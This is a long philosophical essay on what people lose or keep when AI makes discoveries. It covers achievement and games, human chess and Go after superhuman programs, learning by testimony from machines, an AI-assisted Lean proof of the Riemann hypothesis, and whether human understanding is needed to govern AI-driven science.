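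Lederman partly wishes that argument were sound, but he rejects it. If we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, nobody would think Fleming's life had gone any worse, because Fleming relieved a great deal of human suffering and the alien relieved none. Lederman concludes that a discovery's value lies in what it brings about, such as the discoverer's joy, the understanding, or the solution to a real problem.

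The example suggests that being first matters very little by itself, but it doesn't show that discoverers lose nothing to machines, because the alien never shared its penicillin. If it had left a supply in every hospital, Fleming could still have had the joy and the understanding, but he would have saved nobody. Lederman thinks work that meets other people's needs is good in itself, and that everyone should agree we would lose something if it ended. He also thinks love, friendship, art and freely chosen projects could more than make up for that loss.

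Lederman still expects to grieve. He compares the feeling to grief over the decline of the dialects in the Alpine valley where his wife's family lives. The dialects have separate words for boiled and dried chestnuts. People there can reasonably mourn the old ways, although even the elderly don't want to return to a time when they couldn't be sure of a meal. He feels less about William Shanks, for whom he is sad, though he doesn't miss calculation by hand. Shanks published 707 digits of π in 1873, with the first error at the 527th, and later spent years on a table of the reciprocals of primes that a machine of the 1940s could have made in a day.

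Lederman suspects that he minds so much because of his upbringing, and that a later culture will rightly care less about who was first. He may be conceding this too easily. His upbringing explains why he values discovery, but that doesn't make him wrong to value it, any more than people are wrong to value honesty because they were raised to.

In *A Second-Rate Mind's Apology*, the pseudonymous amateur mathematician shoubidouwah (2026) took the proof of the Riemann hypothesis more cheerfully. On the day of the news, shoubidouwah opened a textbook on topology and functional analysis that had been out of reach a few weeks earlier. The author stumbled on Pythagoras's theorem as a child, and expects people to keep having that experience even if nothing they find is new to the world. Amateurs have less to lose than Lederman does, since they were never likely to be the first to prove a result.

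### Needless obstacles

The amateur's theorems are all in books, and it would be quicker to look them up than to prove them. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Golfers want the ball in the hole but agree not to carry it there, because otherwise there would be no golf. The definition also covers Amundsen's and Scott's expeditions, so Lederman prefers the term "artificial projects". Suits thought that if machines met every need, people would be left with playing games.

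In *Games and the Good* (2006), Thomas Hurka explains why a life spent playing games might be a good one. The rules of a game make a simple goal hard to reach, and Hurka thinks that succeeding at something hard is good in itself. He also thinks that loving what is good is itself good, so enjoying a game for its difficulty adds a second good. But he ranks success in a game below equally difficult success at something that produces a great good or prevents a great evil.

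Bradford finds support in hobbies, which show what people think is worth doing for its own sake. People bake bread and brew beer when they could easily buy better, and much of what they do in their spare time is difficult. She even accepts that washing your clothes with a washboard would be an achievement, and says the reason not to bother is that you have better ones to pursue. That reason would weaken if machines took over most of the better ones. But most people with hobbies also have work that somebody needs, so their contentment with hobbies doesn't show that they would be content with nothing else.

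Inquiry also differs from a game because it aims at an answer somebody lacks. Nobody needs a golf ball to be in a hole, but a researcher wants the answer and will normally take the quickest route to it. If she refused to open a library book that contained it, her colleagues would wonder whether she cared about the question. Once an oracle has the answer, working it out unaided looks more like doing a crossword than research. Suits anticipated this in his utopia, where one man wants to do science although computers already hold all the results, and would rather not be told them. Suits also imagined that such a society might go wrong because people who couldn't bear the thought that they were only playing would persuade themselves that long-solved problems needed solving again.

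An inquirer may herself lack understanding, which nobody can simply hand to her. If working through the problem is the best way for her to understand it, the obstacle is necessary after all, and she isn't playing a game in Suits's sense. A student who attempts the exercises before reading the solutions is in this position. But if the mathematician could have gained the same understanding from an hour of the machine's explanations, then most of her three years were a game, though possibly a very good one.

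### Chess and Go since the machines won

Machines have played chess better than people since soon after Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. Karlan reports that by 2020 chess was more popular than ever, judging by registrations on the largest chess website. This suggests that stronger machines hadn't ended interest in the game, though not that they increased it, since many people took up hobbies during that year's lockdowns. Grandmasters still compete for large prizes, and Karlan thinks moves borrowed from engines have made their play more complicated.

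One reader of Lederman's essay complained that computers have reduced much of the world chess championship to technical preparation, and that this is why players turn to Fischer Random, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. Karlan sees the growth of faster forms of chess as a healthy sign, because people are moving to games they still find difficult.

Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, calls the machines a boon for Go because Lee's defeat brought the game to public attention and players gained excellent tools for study. He gives no figures for how many people play, but professionals certainly haven't stopped. His data include 31,559 games between humans from 2016 to mid-2024, or roughly 3,700 a year, compared with about 2,400 a year from 1992 to 2015, though the collectors may just have recorded a larger share of the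 games.

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examines 5.8 million moves from professional Go games played between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. It compares each human move with the best move found by KataGo, a superhuman Go program, using the estimated chance of winning after each. By this measure, human play hardly improved for 66 years, then improved sharply once superhuman programs arrived in 2016 and 2017.

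They also looked for the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in any earlier recorded game. This move should come later as the records grow, but after AlphaGo it suddenly began to come earlier. New moves also got better. Before the programs arrived, new moves left players with a chance of winning about 0.6 percentage points lower than familiar moves did. Afterwards the gap was less than 0.1 points, even though familiar moves had themselves improved by 0.6 points.

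Shin and colleagues found several signs that players had done more than memorise the machine's moves. About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, by which point 99% of games had left the known sequences. Players' replies improved as well when an opponent departed from the machine's line. The study doesn't establish that the programs caused the new moves or that the new moves caused the improvement.

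A natural experiment suggests that training with AI programs helped Go players improve. *Computers and chess masters*, a study of elite chess players that also summarises earlier research on Go, reports that Korean Go players serving in the army without access to a free AlphaGo-style program did not improve significantly, while players with access did. Karlan had worried that only the rich would be able to train with such programs. He was right that access matters but too pessimistic about Go, where a free program came out in early 2017 and Beheim finds such programs everywhere in serious study.

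Later work makes the change look less dramatic. Beheim analysed the first two moves of 118,348 games played since 1600. The mix of openings shifted sharply in 2018, but the pace of change soon returned to its pre-AlphaGo level, and no new family of openings appeared. Young Japanese professionals had transformed the opening far more in the 1930s, without any machine. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often people choose the same move as a program. Professionals seem to have become better and, for a few years, more adventurous, but they also seem to play more like the machines than they used to.

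Serious Go players have always tried both to beat their opponents and to find out how Go ought to be played. The competition has survived very well, but machines now do part of the inquiry, since a player can use a program to check whether an idea is sound. Players still have to decide for themselves during a game, and they still find moves the program wouldn't choose, but they are no longer the final judges of whether those moves are good.

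This may be what Lee missed. *When does AI threaten the meaning of human activities* quotes a 2024 interview in which he said that losing to AI had felt like the collapse of his entire world and that he "could no longer enjoy the game". The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre holds that activities such as chess have internal goods, which people can get only by taking part and trying to meet the activity's standards. Those goods were still available to Lee in 2019, and most professionals evidently kept finding them. But if part of an activity's value lies in enjoying it, someone who despairs because of the machine loses that part, even if the despair is mistaken. Karlan mentions this possibility and thinks it makes achievement implausibly subjective.

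### Could research go the way of chess?

Shoubidouwah suggests that mathematics might become like chess, with competitions and ratings for people who work unaided. That would preserve the effort, the skill and the company of other competitors. Students already have such contests, and adults might well enjoy them too.

But chess has two advantages that most research lacks: its players agree to do without help, and its fans want to see what people can do. The reader who complained about the world championship pointed out that we watch the high jump to see a human jump, whereas we mostly want intellectual work for its product. Lederman replied that we might come to value such work differently. Perhaps we will, but hardly anyone can enjoy a research proof, as Häggström noted, so that change would probably be harder for mathematics than for chess. In medical research, it would be wrong to hold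 the machine back and make patients wait so that people could enjoy the search.

A game also can't provide the experience of discovering something that nobody knows. Another of Lederman's readers, the quantum computing physicist Alex Fischer, explores deep caves in his spare time because they are among the last places on Earth that no human has seen. He wrote that if AI made him obsolete as an explorer of ideas, he might make physics his hobby and caves his purpose in life, at least until robots could explore them too.

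## If a machine supplies the answer, do people know it and understand it?

A robot that reached one of Fischer's caves before him could still tell him what was in it. He would lose the discovery, but he might soon know all about the cave. As machines make more discoveries, people will increasingly learn the results by testimony, as he would. They might know the results without understanding them, and some philosophers would doubt that they even knew them.

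### Knowing something because a machine says so

Most of what people know comes from other people. You know your date of birth because your parents told you, and the distance to the sun because astronomers measured it. Most philosophers accept that a person can know something in this way if the source is reliable and she has no good reason to doubt it. Some, called reductionists, add that she needs positive evidence that the source is reliable. A machine that had answered thousands of checkable questions correctly would meet this stricter condition too, at least for questions of the same kind.

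In an example from Lackey, a visitor to Chicago learns the way to the Sears Tower from a passer-by, who deserves most of the credit for her knowing it. Carter and Gordon, in *On Pritchard, Objectual Understanding and the Value Problem*, explain that Pritchard uses cases like this to argue that knowing something needn't be an achievement. If he is right, people who rely on a machine for answers can know just as much as if they had worked them out themselves.

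Another worry is about the source. It seems natural to think that people can pass on only what they have, like a line of firefighters handing along a bucket. Baggio, in *Counter-closure principles in the age of complex software systems*, states this as a principle: if you know something solely because someone told you, then that person knew it too. A machine with no beliefs would know nothing, so on this principle nobody could come to know anything purely on its word. (Whether machines really do lack knowledge is a separate dispute.)

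Baggio rejects the principle, building on another of Lackey's examples. Stella, a creationist schoolteacher, teaches the theory of evolution accurately from good sources. She doesn't believe what she teaches, so she doesn't know it, but her pupils come to know it from her. Baggio thinks an AI can be in the same position, and imagines a medical program that suggests a rare neurological disease after doctors have failed for five years to explain a man's weakness and pain. The doctors learn from the program what is wrong with him, even though it has no beliefs.

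The medical case is not entirely clear, because the program also recommends a test that can confirm the diagnosis, so the doctors don't have to rely on the program alone. And the biologists behind Stella's sources did know about evolution. One could therefore defend a weaker principle, that somebody at the start of the chain has to know. AlphaFold is a better counterexample to that principle, because it predicted the shapes of proteins that nobody had worked out, and biologists learned the shapes from it. Baggio calls such a system an originator of knowledge. This seems right, and learning from something that has no knowledge itself isn't entirely new, since people have long learned the temperature from thermometers.

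Zagzebski argues in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that you should let a much better judge's view replace your own. She adapts Joseph Raz's argument about political authority. If you conscientiously judge that you are more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working it out yourself, then the authority's belief replaces your other reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. The doctor with the 99% accurate AI illustrates this, since she can expect to do worse whenever she lets her own diagnosis override the AI's.

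Lackey has objected that people who put all their own reasons aside would have no way to notice when an authority said something outrageous. If an oracle with a perfect record told parents to stop feeding their babies, they would have no reason to reject the advice. Zagzebski could reply that such advice is evidence about whether the oracle is still an authority, which people must keep judging for themselves. That is a fair reply, but it means they can't put all their own reasons aside. Deferring can also hinder understanding when the oracle is right. A student who believes a theorem only on the oracle's authority, and has stopped thinking about the other reasons for it, will find it hard to see why it is true.

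### Why understanding is harder to pass on

Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, gives an example that begins with school algebra. Take two whole numbers that are each the sum of two squares, such as 5, which is 2² + 1², and 13, which is 3² + 2². Their product, 65, is also the sum of two squares, 7² + 4². This always happens, and one proof is to multiply out both sides of

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

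and see that they agree. Anyone who does this knows that the theorem is true without taking anybody's word for it. But it remains a mystery why there should be such a formula.

A second proof uses numbers of the form a + bi, where i is a square root of −1. The number a + bi can be drawn as the point a steps to the right and b steps up from a starting point. By Pythagoras's theorem, a² + b² is the square of the point's distance from the start. Multiplying two of these numbers also multiplies their distances, and if a and b are whole numbers in both, they are whole numbers in the result. So the product of the two squared distances is the squared distance of a third such point, which makes it a sum of two squares. The formula no longer looks like a coincidence, and the reader has learned an idea fundamental to modern number theory.

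Avigad argues that a theory of mathematical understanding should be a theory of abilities. For instance, someone who understands a proof can see how a person might have found it and may be able to use its ideas elsewhere. He quotes Henri Poincaré's remark that most people want to know why a proof's steps come in a particular order, as well as whether each is correct. If understanding consists of abilities, that explains why it is harder to pass on than knowledge. A person can pick up a true belief from one sentence but usually needs practice to gain an ability.

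A source may not need to understand a subject to help people understand it. Baggio discusses Lilith, a science teacher invented by the philosopher Federica Malfatti. Lilith privately denies that people cause global warming, but she studies the science and explains it well, and her pupils may come to understand the climate better than she does. A machine might help people in the same way, whatever is going on inside it.

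Several philosophers think understanding is more valuable than knowledge and harder to pass on. Like the credit theorists, Pritchard values success through ability for its own sake, but only when it involves overcoming a significant obstacle or using significant ability. Knowledge often doesn't meet this standard. A small child whose parents tell him that faulty wiring burned the house down knows the cause, but in Pritchard's view he may not understand why it burned down. Someone who does understand has worked out how the facts fit together, which takes effort or skill.

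Pritchard even thinks that people can understand something without knowing it. Suppose a house burns down, and you ask a fire officer why. She correctly tells you that the wiring caused the fire, but everyone else nearby in a fire officer's uniform is on the way to a fancy-dress party and would have told you something false. Pritchard thinks you were too lucky to count as knowing why the house burned down, but that you may still understand why it did. Someone who happened to consult the one trustworthy chatbot out of dozens might be in a similar position.

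In *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003), Kvanvig holds that to understand something is to grasp how a body of information fits together. The swamping argument challenged the value of knowledge because a true belief seems no better for having come from a reliable source. But grasping connections does not depend on where a belief came from. Two people may believe all the same truths about the fire, but if only one of them sees how those truths are connected, she has something the other lacks.

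Carter and Gordon argue, against Pritchard, that some understanding is too easy to be much of an achievement. If you notice that your stopped tumble-dryer is unplugged, you understand why it stopped without needing effort or talent. They suggest that the understanding people value is a rich understanding of a whole subject, which a combustion scientist has and a trainee fire officer lacks, even though both can say why a house burned down.

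This objection matters for anyone who learns from machines. Understanding is more plausibly valuable because it lets us see how things fit together than because it is hard to get, since a patient who finally sees why her treatment works doesn't wish the explanation had been more difficult. On this view, an easy explanation is as good as a hard one. If the value came from difficulty instead, then the better an oracle explained things, the less the resulting understanding would be worth.

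### A proof that nobody had read

Until recently, mathematicians seldom had to choose between knowing that a theorem was true and understanding why, because finding a proof required someone to have the ideas behind it. The Riemann hypothesis separated knowing from understanding on a large scale.

The hypothesis is about the zeta function, which starts from a simple sum:

ζ(s) = 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

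In the eighteenth century, Leonhard Euler discovered how to calculate the same function from the prime numbers alone, so facts about the function are also facts about the primes. Bernhard Riemann extended it to numbers of the form a + bi. He conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, it equals zero only where a is one half. If he was right, the primes are spread so evenly that the number of primes up to x never differs from a standard estimate by much more than the square root of x.

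No human had read through the 17 million lines of Lean, spread over 175,187 files, that Alpöge released on 20 November. The proof also covered the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a larger family of functions. Alpöge had steered the strategy but had not yet mastered all of the mathematics in the proof.

*From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) describes how Lean, which dates from 2013, spares mathematicians much of the repeated checking they used to do by hand. Its kernel, a small program, tests every step against fixed logical rules. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran four checks on the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that all the files compiled and that the final theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. The kernel accepted every file on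 a second pass. Another kernel, which other programmers had written independently, checked the 1,484,729 definitions and results that the theorems depend on and found no errors.

These checks finished on 21 November, the same day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof. Rubinstein also set out the five final theorems and explained why they have the same meaning as the two hypotheses, which no kernel can check.

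On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, and a more readable one with 300,000. By the next day the short version had passed six different proof-checking kernels. People then had at least as much reason to believe the Riemann hypothesis as they have to believe most theorems with long proofs. Yet McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

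Knowing that a theorem is true can be useful even to people who don't understand its proof. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller found a fast test for whether a number is prime, and showed that it never makes a mistake if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true. If a machine proved the hypothesis, anyone could rely on Miller's test without understanding the proof.

### What people have understood since

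With the help of three AI systems, Rubinstein wrote a 164-page guide to the proof by 21 November and a 265-page version a day later. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a certain sum over powers of primes. It reduces this inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. A reader can therefore learn how the argument ends and what the rest of it must prove, but has to trust the Lean code for much of that proof.

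Others soon joined in. McBurnett's list, which runs to the end of November, includes a 45-page outline of the shorter proof by Rubinstein and a 73-page account that Claude drafted for Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University, which states exactly which steps it assumes without proof. Bartosz Naskręcki built an interactive map of the argument with links to the code. The company Axiom extended the method to further number systems, although its result still depends on three published theorems that it did not formalize or prove. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026) is an animated introduction for complete beginners that Claude Fable 5.2 wrote at Casey Dunn's request. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne talk about the proof.

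This is remarkably fast, but it is hard to tell how much of it reflects human understanding. AI systems drafted many of the explanations, and an explanation can exist before anyone understands it. The crowd in Cambridge is good evidence that people want to understand the proof, but weaker evidence that they understand it.

An earlier case is more encouraging. In May 2026 an OpenAI model refuted a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich says that a week later people used ideas from the AI's solution to settle an apparently unrelated question, the sum-product problem. Applying ideas from one solution to another problem is the kind of ability Avigad has in mind.

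Machines helped with two pieces of work on the Navier–Stokes problem, but people seem to have understood one much better than the other. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) reports that Buckmaster explained the main ideas of his work with Alpöge to Terence Tao in a half-hour telephone call. OpenAI's proof was a 166-page text with 616,000 lines of Lean, and as far as Gamburd could tell, nobody had read the whole text. Gamburd accepts computers in mathematics and objects only when "the understanding leaves". Computers also did much of the work in proving the four-colour theorem in 1976 and, later, the Kepler conjecture about stacking spheres, but people devised the strategies and could explain them.

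### From a first proof to a textbook

In a lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians four months before the Riemann proof, Tao had warned that a major result might soon have a verified proof that nobody could explain. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the essay based on that lecture, begins with the obvious goal of solving as many problems as possible and asks what would go wrong if mathematicians pursued only that. They would get a lot of false proofs, so they need to check them. Then they would get correct proofs that nobody understood. By repeatedly amending the goal, Tao arrives at five stages:

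1. generating a proof;
2. verifying that it is correct;
3. communicating it clearly;
4. getting other mathematicians to digest and accept it;
5. absorbing it into the definitive theory of the field.

Tao thinks AI has already sped up the first two stages considerably, but that its record at explaining proofs is mixed. It writes fluently but tends to explain trivial steps at length and skim over the interesting ones. He also argues that a proof can be too polished. When human authors struggle with a step, they often leave traces, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, from which readers can see where to slow down. As a young man he wrote frustrated notes on a paper by Jean Bourgain, but he learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers.

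The fifth stage is the slowest. Mathematicians restate a result in its natural general form, find a better proof, connect it with related results and put it into textbooks. Avigad and Rebecca Morris studied how this happened to Dirichlet's theorem that certain regular sequences of numbers contain infinitely many primes. Dirichlet published it in 1837, and the last proof in their history dates from 1927. The Riemann proof had gone through Tao's first two stages by 21 November, and the third was well under way within days. If Dirichlet's theorem is any guide, the fifth could take decades, though machines may shorten it.

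Tao considers this last stage the most valuable. He points out that many applications become possible only after people have fully digested a theory, and that AI itself learned mathematics from the results of this process. These good reasons are mostly instrumental, and they might not apply to a superintelligence that could use a raw proof directly and no longer needed textbooks. Tao is discussing a less capable AI, though, and asks readers to assume only that it will soon manage a reasonable share of research tasks at a reasonable cost.

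He also thinks AI can do least to speed up the fifth stage, because that stage requires broad agreement among mathematicians. This might remain true even with superintelligent AI. A superintelligence could write the best textbook on prime numbers, but people would still have to read it and decide to teach from it.

If the instrumental reasons disappeared, the case for the later stages would rest on something more like the view of William Thurston, whom both Tao and Avigad quote. In his essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), Thurston wrote that mathematicians succeed if their work helps people understand mathematics and think about it more clearly. He denied that they are trying to meet "some abstract production quota of definitions, theorems and proofs". He thought the controversy over the four-colour theorem arose because people wanted to understand the proof as well as know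 the result, and had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true. He compared these people to beginners who have a computer print the first 10,000 primes and then find that they didn't want the list after all.

Mathematicians have started to turn such views into rules. The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, appeared in June 2026. Its 23 recommendations include disclosing the tools used, supplying formal proofs where feasible and keeping credit and responsibility with humans. Tao proposes the stricter rule that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He would treat a proof that nobody can explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. By that standard, the Riemann proof was incomplete when Alpöge released it, even though there was no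 real doubt about the theorem.

### What is a proof supposed to do?

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede would go further than Tao. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that a proof differs from testimony because a mathematician can, in principle, check it without trusting anyone. To check it, she has to be able to follow it. They conclude that, to justify mathematical beliefs, proofs have had to be intelligible and contain ideas that experts can share. In their view, the AI's "proofs" have so far provided neither insight nor understanding.

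They are right that most people who now believe the Riemann hypothesis believe it because others told them. But this was already true of nearly every famous theorem, and even specialists often rely on each other. Klainerman writes that the proof of his results on black hole stability runs to well over two thousand pages across many technical papers, so few people can have checked all of it. Rubinstein published the scripts for his checks so that anyone with enough computing power can repeat them. Someone who repeats them has to trust the kernels, but not Alpöge or Anthropic.

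A human attempt at the same problem strengthens the case for formal proof. Alessandro Masullo wrote a 940-page manuscript claiming to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that Masullo himself described it as far from ready. About ninety people and their AI agents translated it into Lean. McBurnett reports that they found 293 statements that were false as printed and showed that the argument depended on a step equivalent to the hypothesis. Masullo's manuscript was written for people to read, but it was a worse way to find out whether the hypothesis was true than the proof nobody had read.

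De Toffoli and Duede know that human proofs contain gaps and mistakes. Their argument is more persuasive as a claim about what proofs are for besides establishing truth. Proofs have traditionally also given people the ideas that explain why a theorem is true. The Lean code showed very well that the theorem was true but did little to explain why. Whether anyone will provide that explanation matters more than whether the code should be called a proof.

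Others are less troubled by the gap. Timothy Nguyen welcomes truths that lie beyond human understanding, and there is a good case for doing so, because the alternative to a proof nobody understands is often no proof at all. In October 2026 people neither knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true nor understood why. By December they knew it was true and had a proof to study, and learning this had not reduced anyone's understanding.

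A machine's answer might still hinder future understanding if mathematicians miss what they would have learned by working on the problem themselves. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker quotes Tao's warning that a machine that solves a problem too early, without showing how, could leave the field worse off. This seems a real danger when people lose interest in a problem once they have the answer. The Riemann hypothesis has so far attracted more attention since its proof than before, but it is the most famous problem in mathematics, and mathematicians might forget a minor conjecture once it is solved.

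Baker thinks the main purpose of mathematics is to improve human understanding, and he already uses AI to understand ideas that interest him. He suspects many colleagues are pessimistic because they love the feeling of illumination that comes with proving something new. If he is right, they could lose a great deal even if everyone understood more mathematics.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak expects machines to take over much of the explaining too. In Windows on Theory's *Math after AI*, he warns that anyone hoping AI is inherently unable to pose problems, write expositions or build theories will be disappointed. But he thinks people will be able to keep up, because they have always handled complexity by finding better abstractions. Some of the best minds in history took a very long time to arrive at general relativity, and universities now teach it to undergraduates. AI could compress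 its own findings in the same way. People might not follow every step, just as nobody today checks by hand that a computer has multiplied two large numbers correctly.

If Barak is right, it was a mistake to look for a stage in Tao's list that machines can't help with. The human part would be the understanding itself, and it would matter little who wrote the explanation. One weakness in his historical evidence is that people discovered general relativity, so at least one human mind had to be able to understand it. It isn't surprising that others could learn it once teachers had simplified it. A machine's discoveries don't have to be understandable to any human.

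### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Chess offers some evidence about whether people can learn ideas that began in a machine. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's neural network for ideas people might not have.

The researchers compared the lines of play that AlphaZero chose with alternatives it rejected, and looked for patterns of activity in the network that distinguished the two. They kept a pattern only if it was both teachable and novel. A pattern counted as teachable if training a weaker version of the program on positions that illustrated it helped that version choose AlphaZero's moves in new positions. It counted as novel if it was more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

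Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving patterns. They studied the moves AlphaZero would have played, then tried new puzzles based on the same patterns. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set, although some improved much more than others.

The study had only four players and no comparison group, so they may have improved through practice, or the later puzzles may have happened to suit them. The result is still suggestive, because players at that level already know most of what people know about chess. They learned from examples, without anyone stating the ideas in words. If understanding consists of abilities, they gained some understanding. But they may not have been able to explain what they had learned, and being able to explain something is usually part of understanding it.

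The experiment provides less evidence about what people can't learn, because Schut and colleagues deliberately discarded any pattern that a weaker program failed to pick up. AlphaZero may have contained other patterns that would have baffled the grandmasters, but the experiment was not designed to find them.

### If nobody can explain it to us

Gamburd expects machines will soon produce proofs that no person could understand in a lifetime. He argues that training rewards machines for proofs that satisfy the proof checker, not for readable ones. The problem may be temporary. The Riemann proof became more than 200 times shorter within five days once people set out to shorten it, and companies could reward machines for clear explanations as well as correct ones.

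Some proofs may stay long no matter how hard anyone tries to shorten them. Avigad mentions programs that settle certain combinatorial problems with proofs that fill terabytes, largely by working through huge numbers of cases. There may be no better reason why such a result is true. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that some mathematical facts don't follow from any principles simpler than the facts themselves. If a truth is like that, people who know it and have checked it by computer aren't missing an explanation that a superintelligence could give them, because there isn't one.

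The situation would be different if an explanation existed but people couldn't grasp it. In *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) suggest that AI systems might develop new kinds of mathematics that they can share with one another but can't explain to humans. In that case, they think, insisting on human understanding might only slow progress. They don't recommend giving up on explanation, partly for the practical reason that people find it harder to test and supervise a system that only predicts.

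Shalyt and colleagues think that much of AI's recent work in physics is already somewhat like this. Physicists moved roughly from predicting patterns to finding laws, such as Kepler's, and then to finding principles that explained the laws. Early AI systems in science searched for equations, but many of the most successful recent ones, such as the weather program GraphCast, make excellent predictions without explicit equations. Shalyt and colleagues compare them with ancient astronomical instruments, which people used to predict eclipses without knowing about gravity. The comparison shows that people can get a lot of use out of predictions they can't explain. But eclipses did have an explanation, and people were eventually able to find and understand it.

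How much people would lose if they couldn't understand an explanation depends on how much of the discovery they could still grasp. If a machine proved the Riemann hypothesis, everyone who can follow the statement of the hypothesis could know that it is true, even if they never understood why. They could also learn what follows from it, and perhaps a simplified version of the argument. Kvanvig and others hold that understanding comes in degrees, so people could understand the discovery in part. Most of us already understand quantum mechanics only in part, but we can assume that some physicist understands it better.

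The hardest case is a discovery that people couldn't state. Nobody can learn something by testimony if they can't grasp what the speaker is saying, so people would neither know nor understand the discovery. They would have only its effects, such as a new material or a forecast that kept coming true. Shalyt and colleagues point out that people might even find it difficult to recognise that a machine had made such a discovery.

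Such truths would limit what people could learn from machines, but they wouldn't make what people could learn any less worth understanding. Unlike a dog, which can't follow algebra but doesn't know that algebra exists, people would know that there was something they couldn't understand, and some would surely mind. They would still have the zeta function to study, along with everything else a machine could explain to them, which might well be more than anyone could learn in a lifetime.

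## Do people need to understand the world in order to govern it?

A society could live comfortably on discoveries that nobody in it understood. It might have new materials, better drugs and reliable forecasts, yet be unable to decide for itself what to do with them. In their October 2026 paper, Heidari and Mohseni consider this the central danger of a world in which AI does science better than people do.

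### Three reasons and a test

On one view, an indispensable aim of science is "durable, collective human understanding". This understanding is collective because no one person has to grasp everything, as long as the members of a community do so between them. It is durable because each generation passes it on.

Heidari and Mohseni give three reasons for wanting people to understand the world. First, understanding is worth having for its own sake. Second, it lets people catch errors. An AI that has been more accurate than people so far may go wrong in a new field, and its accuracy doesn't prove that it pursues human aims. To confirm its reliability or its aims, people need evidence that doesn't come wholly from the AI itself. Third, collective self-determination depends on understanding. A society governs itself only if its members can decide together what to pursue, and Heidari and Mohseni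 think people can't contest or correct what they don't understand.

From these reasons they derive a test. People may delegate a research task to AI if it meets two requirements:

1. Understanding: the scientific community can still independently understand, defend and contest the results, and keeps the skills to do so.
2. Direction: people who answer for their decisions still judge which questions matter and what the findings mean.

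An AI could screen thousands of compounds for a new drug, but a named researcher would have to answer for the choice of research question and have real authority to reject the AI's proposals. How much a field can delegate depends on where its understanding comes from. In a review of published trials, understanding comes mainly from combining the results, so an AI can find and sort the papers. An ethnographer learns about a community through her relationships with its members, so sending an AI in her place would change the research.

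Nobody can see whether a scientist thought about her results before asking an AI what they meant. Heidari and Mohseni would therefore rely on talks and examinations, where she must defend her work without AI. They would also have beginners do the skill-building parts of research unaided until they are competent.

### Five objections

The most serious objection is that more people will die if science slows down. Heidari and Mohseni reply that their test only determines what counts as understood, so patients can use a drug that works before anyone can explain it. They also allow an urgent track, on which AI does the research without anyone trying to follow it. This track is only for exceptional stakes, and the people affected or their representatives must decide democratically to use it. Researchers must then disclose that they used it and give the results priority for later explanation.

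These replies remove much of the conflict, though Heidari and Mohseni admit that money spent explaining a treatment that already works can't also be spent on finding another. The urgent track may also cover more than they intend. Tens of millions of people die of disease every year, and if an AI could prevent many of those deaths, most of medicine could count as exceptionally urgent.

Another objection is that everyone already depends on experts. The reply is that when you rely on an engineer, she understands the bridge, and you can question her and hold her to account. If no human understands an AI's output, there is no such person to question or hold to account. This is a real difference, even if the person driving over the bridge doesn't notice it.

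Heidari and Mohseni give two reasons why an AI that understands the bridge shouldn't count as a member of the scientific community. The first is that understanding serves human ends only when humans hold it. This is close to circular, since an AI's understanding of bridges serves people who want to cross rivers. The second, better reason is that present AI systems stake no reputation on their claims, and a community can't sanction them as it can its members. Heidari and Mohseni accept that this could change, and that people might then have to consider sharing direction with AI. They would still want human checks until people could confirm an AI's reliability and aims without relying on AI.

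An AI that knew human values perfectly could choose research questions that suited the public better than those scientists and funders choose now. Heidari and Mohseni welcome its proposals but compare the situation to an election whose result an AI can predict with certainty. Announcing the winner would not replace the election, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. Similarly, people form their values partly by arguing about what to do, and an AI that decided for them would skip the process that makes the decision theirs. Heidari and Mohseni would reserve full deliberation for important matters and let people delegate routine choices.

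The analogy is persuasive about who has the right to decide, but it is less helpful on how much people have to understand, because an election has the same authority even when most voters know little about economics.

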